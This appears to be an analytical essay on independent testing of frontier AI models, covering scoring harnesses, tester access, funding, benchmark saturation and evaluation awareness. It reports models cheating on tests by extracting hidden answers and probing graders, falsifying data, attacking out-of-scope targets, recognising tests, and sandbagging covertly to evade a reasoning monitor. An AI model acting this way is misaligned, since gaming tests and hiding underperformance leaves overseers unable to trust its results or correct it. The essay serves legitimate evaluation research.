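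Comparing models tested on different harnesses is a mistake whatever the purpose. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score but 37 points below the widely reported figure.

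### One model with three time horizons

METR summarises how well a model works on its own as a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily run for two hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

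When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
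- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left.
- If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to and stopped trying once it found a shortcut. If the worry is hacking, finding an exploit in the test may even be evidence of the dangerous ability. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could apply the same scoring rule and still get a different number.

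However, the scoring rule did not change METR's conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach was reasonable, but METR's own measurement contributed little to the decision.

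METR's estimates can be imprecise even for models that score much lower. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

### What testers found when they compared results

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested whether their results would agree by running the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then known, published their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

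| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

When the teams shared their code and logs, they traced the gap in maths to differences in how their software extracted answers from the model's output and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. Once they had fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose almost to the American level.

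The gap on the reading test arose because the US team chose to spend extra time tuning its prompt, while the other two chose to keep theirs basic. Debugging could not close this gap because nobody had made a mistake. The network responded by reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies, so that readers could see how much the strategy mattered.

Both tests were probably too easy for the models of the time, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about a modern test of biological or cyber risk. But testers have many more settings to choose when they test agents, so their results have more chances to differ. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the network's second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. In the third exercise, with models E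 and F, the institutes divided most of the variations among themselves, so it is better evidence about settings than about whether independent teams agree.

The British and American institutes also jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment in late 2024. They ran separate, complementary tests, which covered more ground than running the same tests twice but don't show whether the institutes would have got the same results.

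In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some external filters to allow this. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

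Both companies were right to warn against precise comparisons, because each company's tools put the other's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic used a text-only harness it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, often by writing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of this difference to its own software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI made the same complaint about ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

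OpenAI's automatic grader tended to mark a refusal as a failure if the model redirected the user politely instead of refusing bluntly, and this happened more often with the Claude models. After checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader caused most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. Another OpenAI test may have favoured Claude because it replayed attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's models.

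Anthropic's own methods also sometimes gave different results. Its main automated audit found o3 more resistant to misuse than Claude Opus 4. A second audit, which searched for harmful behaviour without set scenarios, found no advantage for o3 over the Claude models.

The two companies do not seem to have published a second exchange. Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of coordination and require experience with unfamiliar models. OpenAI thought that more standardized testing software would make them easier, and that bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI were particularly useful in this area.

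### Which differences would a common method remove?

A common method would remove differences that come from how testers count and score attempts. If both developers in the example had allowed ten attempts, both would have expected a score of about 40%. A common rule for scoring cheating would stop one tester from reporting 11 hours and another 270. Sharing code and logs would expose many of the technical errors. None of this requires a central tester. The three institutes resolved the GSM8K gap by exchanging files.

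It is less clear that every tester should use the same harness. The network's guide recommends that scoring always be comparable, but that prompts and settings can vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Anthropic's experience supports this, since a harness built for Claude was not an equal test for OpenAI's models. A common method could instead give testers the same time and budget to get the best out of each model. More skilled testers would still get higher scores, but readers would know how much effort went into each result.

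Sampling error would also remain unless the method required more attempts and more tasks. Compatible methods would reduce it a little because testers could pool their results.

No agreement on rules would resolve the doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol. If every tester treated cheating as failure, they might all report about 11 hours without knowing what Sol could have done on the tasks where it cheated. Their matching results would make the number look more certain than it was. To learn more, testers would need tasks that are harder to cheat on.

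The second premise is therefore well supported for scores but only plausible for verdicts. METR reached one verdict on Sol despite estimates that differed more than twentyfold, because it had other evidence, and developers also weigh several tests together. A difference between testers is most likely to matter when a model is close to a threshold and the verdict depends mostly on one test. Anthropic's hedged CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 suggests that some models are that close. Two teams could test directly whether verdicts differ by each carrying out a full evaluation of the same unreleased model without seeing the other's results, but only if its developer gave both of them enough access.

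## How much access do outside testers get, and who decides?

The developer normally decides which version of a model an outside tester can use, for how long, and what the tester may publish. These terms limit what a test can show, however good the tester is. They would also limit a central tester, which would need the same access and permissions from developers that METR and UK AISI need now.

### What access consists of

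*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside. Black-box access can still include a version of the model without safety training, the option to switch off the filters, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). The chain of thought helps a tester tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to.

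Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The tester may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, and may fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, the tester can also read and change the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and use its gradients, which guide changes to the model during training.

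The information given to outside testers can cover the training data, the set-up of the finished product, the developer's own tests and its safeguards. A tester who hasn't seen the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) may think the model can't answer a question when it has been told not to. Developers sometimes give an assurance instead of documents. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

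According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or rerun tests that failed. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because a tester who can read log-probabilities needs fewer samples, but extra documents help little if the tester has no time to read them.

Rate limits, which cap how often a tester can query the model, matter most when a tester is looking for rare failures. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose four testers share a connection that allows 1,200 attempts. If each makes 300 attempts and sees no failures, each can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of success. A single tester who saw no failures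 in all 1,200 attempts could rule out rates above about 0.25%, and at that rate the attacker's chance would be 22%. The four could get the same result by running an identical test and pooling their data, which is an argument for shared methods even if nobody gets more access.

Outside testers' right to publish also varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists several arrangements that companies could report. Under the most open, evaluators publish after the release without the company's approval. Under others, the company reviews the findings first and may redact them, or it promises to include an independently written report, unredacted, in its model card.

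### What a tester can conclude at each level

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with safeguards-off versions and chain of thought | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Basic assurance; finding obvious weaknesses |
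| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | Product settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Better estimates of what the model can do; harder tests of safeguards |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, training with a custom objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Probably the most accurate assessment, including of hidden abilities |

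The access level matters more when testers find nothing dangerous than when they find something. A tester who gets working attack code out of a model through a black-box connection has shown that the model can write it. If the tester fails, fine-tuning might still have brought the ability out, so "no dangerous capability found" means more at AL2 than at AL1. At AL3, the tester can also check the model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

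Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the test result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. The levels are their interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The code is more specific about time, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues therefore include 20 business days in their lowest level, so a tester who gets a week is below AL1 regardless of how much access they have to the model.

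### What testers get in practice

Outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is barely enough time for UK AISI's lightest round of automated tests and leaves none for expert red teaming.

Conditions seem to have worsened for some testers since then. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some were getting days of access instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they quickly hit the limit and couldn't run large evaluations before release.

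Developers have reported longer periods. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked them for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before a release. One chose "more than three weeks", which meant three to five weeks on the survey's scale, and another chose "more than two weeks", which meant two to three. The second answer falls short of the EU's 20 business days. These answers don't contradict the testers' complaints, because a company can give one evaluator three weeks and everyone else a few days.

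The depth of access also varies between testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores. This access is close to AL2 for testing safeguards. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

OpenAI has since given some outsiders much more access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but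 the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for "embedded" assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would share material as each evaluation required, including source code, training data and versions of models from different points in training. Goodfire will also analyse the internals of models, which goes beyond the black-box testing that was usual in January.

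This is still less access than an employee gets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

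Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer review. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

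These agreements mainly concern how models behave during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. They don't give biosecurity or cyber testers more days with a new model. As thezvi points out, none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

### Britain loses and regains access

UK AISI is backed by the UK government but has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This lack of legal power became a practical problem in September 2026.

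That month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic explained that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. De Zoete added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

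On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either the US had finished testing GPT-6 Astra before UK AISI tested it, or it had not applied the policy consistently. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (Business Standard) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

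The US government had been taking more control over access for months. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI reflected updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government 30 days before releasing them more broadly, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. By August the administration was also deciding which partners could use the two companies' most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

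If British testers have to wait for American testers to finish, they can test a model before its release only if the Americans take less than the full 30 days or the company delays the launch. The stated reason for the request was to secure US systems before partners received the models. This could justify a short delay for a model that is good at hacking, but the delay also means that fewer people look for flaws before release.

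The White House restored the UK's access after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and The Telegraph's on 11 October. The institute was already without Mythos 5.1 before 24 September.

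On 12 October Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, The Indian Express reported. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. He expected to be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

UK AISI appears to have later regained access to both companies' models. It tested the model underlying Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November. In December it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested without the usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The interruption was therefore short, but it shows that even a well-funded public tester can lose access because of a foreign government's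 decision.

### Who pays, and who can withdraw access

A tester who depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient with its models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about testers who own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. They want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

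Testers have dealt with this in different ways. METR relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI companies but pays for its public ones itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. However, it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks in its public tracker with Nvidia, whose chips many developers buy. Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods.

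A tester that refuses payment still depends on the developer, which can deny it access next time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their private models voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side." He thinks the short windows and limited connections result from this. The common fund would solve the payment problem, but testers would still depend on developers for access unless developers also had to admit the assessors the fund chose.

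Testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied having shared any company secrets. Wang, by contrast, wrote that the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that she had earlier needed this access for work and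 couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). METR declined to comment.

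Outsiders can't tell whether the three researchers mishandled information, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. But OpenAI's wording suggests that contact with outside evaluators was part of the case against them. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also said that the dispute concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors in November. Still, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong has good reason to say less to an assessor, even if the dismissals were justified.

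### Do the developers' reasons justify the limits?

Developers have good reasons to limit access, but each reason justifies only some of the limits.

One reason to limit access is the risk that someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, and that even log-probabilities can reveal something about its size and design. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers, having testers work through a controlled interface or on site, and logging what they do. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send the weights to a small non-profit, but a weak reason to give a black-box tester five days instead of 20, because that tester never gets the weights. Extra time does give a malicious tester, or someone who has stolen a tester's password,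 more opportunity to misuse a version without safeguards, so developers should vet testers and monitor their accounts.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit access to documents and staff. An assessor who works with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and Slack messages contain much that has nothing to do with safety. Non-disclosure agreements and cool-off periods help, but assessors still remember what they learned. This could justify keeping assessors out of some channels or redacting a report, but not hiding that redactions exist. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently in the summer.

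Some findings are dangerous to publish. A working method for getting past a filter would help attackers, and a detailed biology transcript might too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable if it has an end date. The danger justifies publishing less or later, but not letting testers see less. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards that METR and Redwood found, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

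The short windows probably have more to do with launch dates than with any security concern. Twenty business days is four weeks, during which the developer earns nothing from a finished model and a competitor may release its own. Supervising testers also takes employees' time. If the developer keeps changing the model during testing, the results may not apply to the version it releases.

Developers can avoid much of this delay by letting testers start on an earlier version, as METR did with Mythos 5.2, and use the last week to check what has changed. This works only if the earlier version isn't weaker than the final one. Shared, rate-limited connections are harder to justify, because a company days away from serving a model to the public can probably spare enough computing power for a few testers.

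## Which parts of testing become harder as models become more capable?

Besides better access, testers need tasks that the newest model can't already do, people to compare it with, time to finish before the next release, and a model that behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. The third premise of the case against lab-by-lab testing is that separate efforts cannot keep up as models improve. This is true only if testing is getting harder and working separately is part of the reason.

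### Task suites run out

Testers can use a task suite to tell models apart only while the models still fail some of the tasks. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished maths problems, came out, the best models solved less than 2% of it. OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25%, which Coefficient Giving cited as an example of how quickly models improve. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched a harder level, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

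Dangerous capability tests also become less useful as models improve. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired the two cyber tests it had used for its High threshold because they were saturated, and said it might retire two of its four biology tests for High. Replacements can become saturated just as fast. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, was new in the same card, and Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts.

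A high score on an older test may also come partly from memory. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. That version will have the same problem once a model has trained on data from that summer.

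Long tasks are especially scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the top of its confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR still calls its intervals very wide. On the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with the current suite.

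A small suite is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

Harder tasks can be expensive to make. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, built on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models. Responsible testers also report vulnerabilities so that the software's maintainers can fix them, and later models can learn from the published fixes.

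Some test suites still leave models plenty of room to improve, however. On a test of predicting how well modified viral shells package their contents, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, both below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges set by Irregular, a security company that tested it. How long a suite stays useful depends on the skill it measures, and suites for software and cyber skills seem to be becoming outdated fastest.

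### Human baselines cost more as tasks get longer

METR estimates how long a task takes a person by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The cost grows with the length of the task.

Suppose a tester wants baselines for 50 tasks of 16 hours each, has three people attempt every task and pays them $150 an hour. This costs 50 × 16 × 3 × $150 = $360,000. If the task length needed to test new models doubles every four months, tasks will have to be eight times as long after a year, and the same exercise will cost $2.88 million. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months or less. With a doubling every eight months, the cost after a year would be about $1 million.

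Failed attempts add to the cost because only successful ones give a completion time. If half fail, each usable time costs twice as much. Long tasks also delay testing. A task eight times as long takes 128 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work, so a tester who starts collecting baselines when a new model arrives will probably finish after its release.

Testers therefore often rely on estimates of how long tasks take people. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and AISI used expert estimates for the length of its cyber and software tasks. Estimating takes less work than timing people, but if the experts guess twice the true length for every task, the model's time horizon will also be double what it should be. METR thinks even its measured times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every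 day.

A baseline from one field also can't be used for another. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models are bad at seeing what is on the screen.

Comparing models with people also becomes less informative once the models outperform experts. On AISI's biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, and by late 2025 the best models had exceeded that baseline by up to 60%. This shows that the models know more than the experts on those questions, but not how much knowledge beyond the experts' would be dangerous.

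OpenAI has no direct human baseline for its newest biology tests. In one, a model must predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set 0.60 as the score that should cause alarm after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing a threshold was difficult. Astra's best score was 0.40. The 0.60 threshold is an informed opinion, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's four biology tests for High come from experts' measured performance.

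### Running the tests costs more at the frontier

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They tracked the cost of the best-scoring model over time on each of three sets of tasks: science questions, competition maths problems and software repairs. They calculated costs by multiplying the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest token price available at the time. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

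At these rates, a test that costs $10,000 this year would cost between $30,000 and $180,000 next year. The range is wide because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark. The estimate leaves out newer tests of long agent tasks, which Gundlach and colleagues think are becoming prohibitively expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of any given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The two results are compatible. If tokens fall to a tenth of their price but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the best score costs ten times as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites faster declines, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed capability, depending on the benchmark and the score.

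As models solve the existing tasks, testers have to move on to harder ones, which can take longer to run. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra attacked a browser for 29 hours, with up to 64 copies working as subagents, and then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Falling prices make it easier to check whether a cheap new model is as dangerous as last year's leading models. They can also help with testing the newest models when the tasks stay the same. Irregular estimated that Astra cost about a third as much per solved challenge as GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

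### New models arrive before testers finish with the old ones

The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the test software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review the runs that may involve cheating. METR also has several developers to cover and other work to do. In early September 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a published horizon, and it had added no new model since May. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity.

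Pre-release testers have even less time. Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether monitoring would catch Astra misbehaving during agent tasks. OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models 19 days after Astra. On the same day, it corrected some of Astra's published health scores because it had misconfigured the test.

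Not every release needs the full set of tests. METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best, since its measurements aren't precise enough for the difference to matter. A tester can give small updates only a light round like UK AISI's, but must then rely on the developer's judgment, or on the light round's results, to identify large jumps correctly.

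### Models recognise tests and cheat in them

More money and staff can ease the pressure on tasks, baselines, computing and time, but they help less when a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

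Evaluation awareness seems to increase with capability. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary source, gives a detection rate of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. It also describes a study of 15 open models in which larger models were better at recognising tests.

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests without saying so. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Suppose that Astra never falsifies data when it recognises a test. If it recognised this test in half of the runs, it falsified data in 0.34% of the other half, which is still low. If it recognised the test in 99% of the runs but rarely mentioned this in its reasoning, it falsified data in 17% of the remaining runs. Apollo's result is compatible with both, so the tester needs to know how often the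 model recognises tests without mentioning it.

The chain of thought is becoming less reliable evidence of whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI asked models to control how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. If a future model mentions tests less often in its reasoning, it could be recognising fewer of them, or it could have stopped writing about the ones it recognises.

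A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a bad result less alarming. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the scope of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has identified the targets as fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

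Cheating also distorts capability scores, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Park (2026) reports in *No Lab Scores Above C- on Existential Safety* that a May 2026 METR study found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. Park's article is second-hand and appears to be machine-written, so the figure needs some caution. If it is right, counting those runs as failures would lower a 50% success rate on such tasks to 42% or less.

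A model could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted. In its tests up to October 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag only when someone prompted them to. But a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, and reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check this.

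### How much of the testing can AI do?

AI systems also help testers keep up with more capable models. OpenAI uses models to write attacks for its jailbreak tests, and takes half of the prompts from an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training. Models may eventually supply harder cyber tasks as well. Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during one of its tests. A developer also told EquiStamp that there was no need to buy new vulnerabilities because its model could search for them.

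OpenAI's largest automated test would be impractical for human testers. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn. One language model simulated the tools, and another classified any misbehaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. A test with a few hundred tasks would probably have missed behaviour this rare. Employees also produce new tasks every day, so OpenAI can keep refreshing the test.

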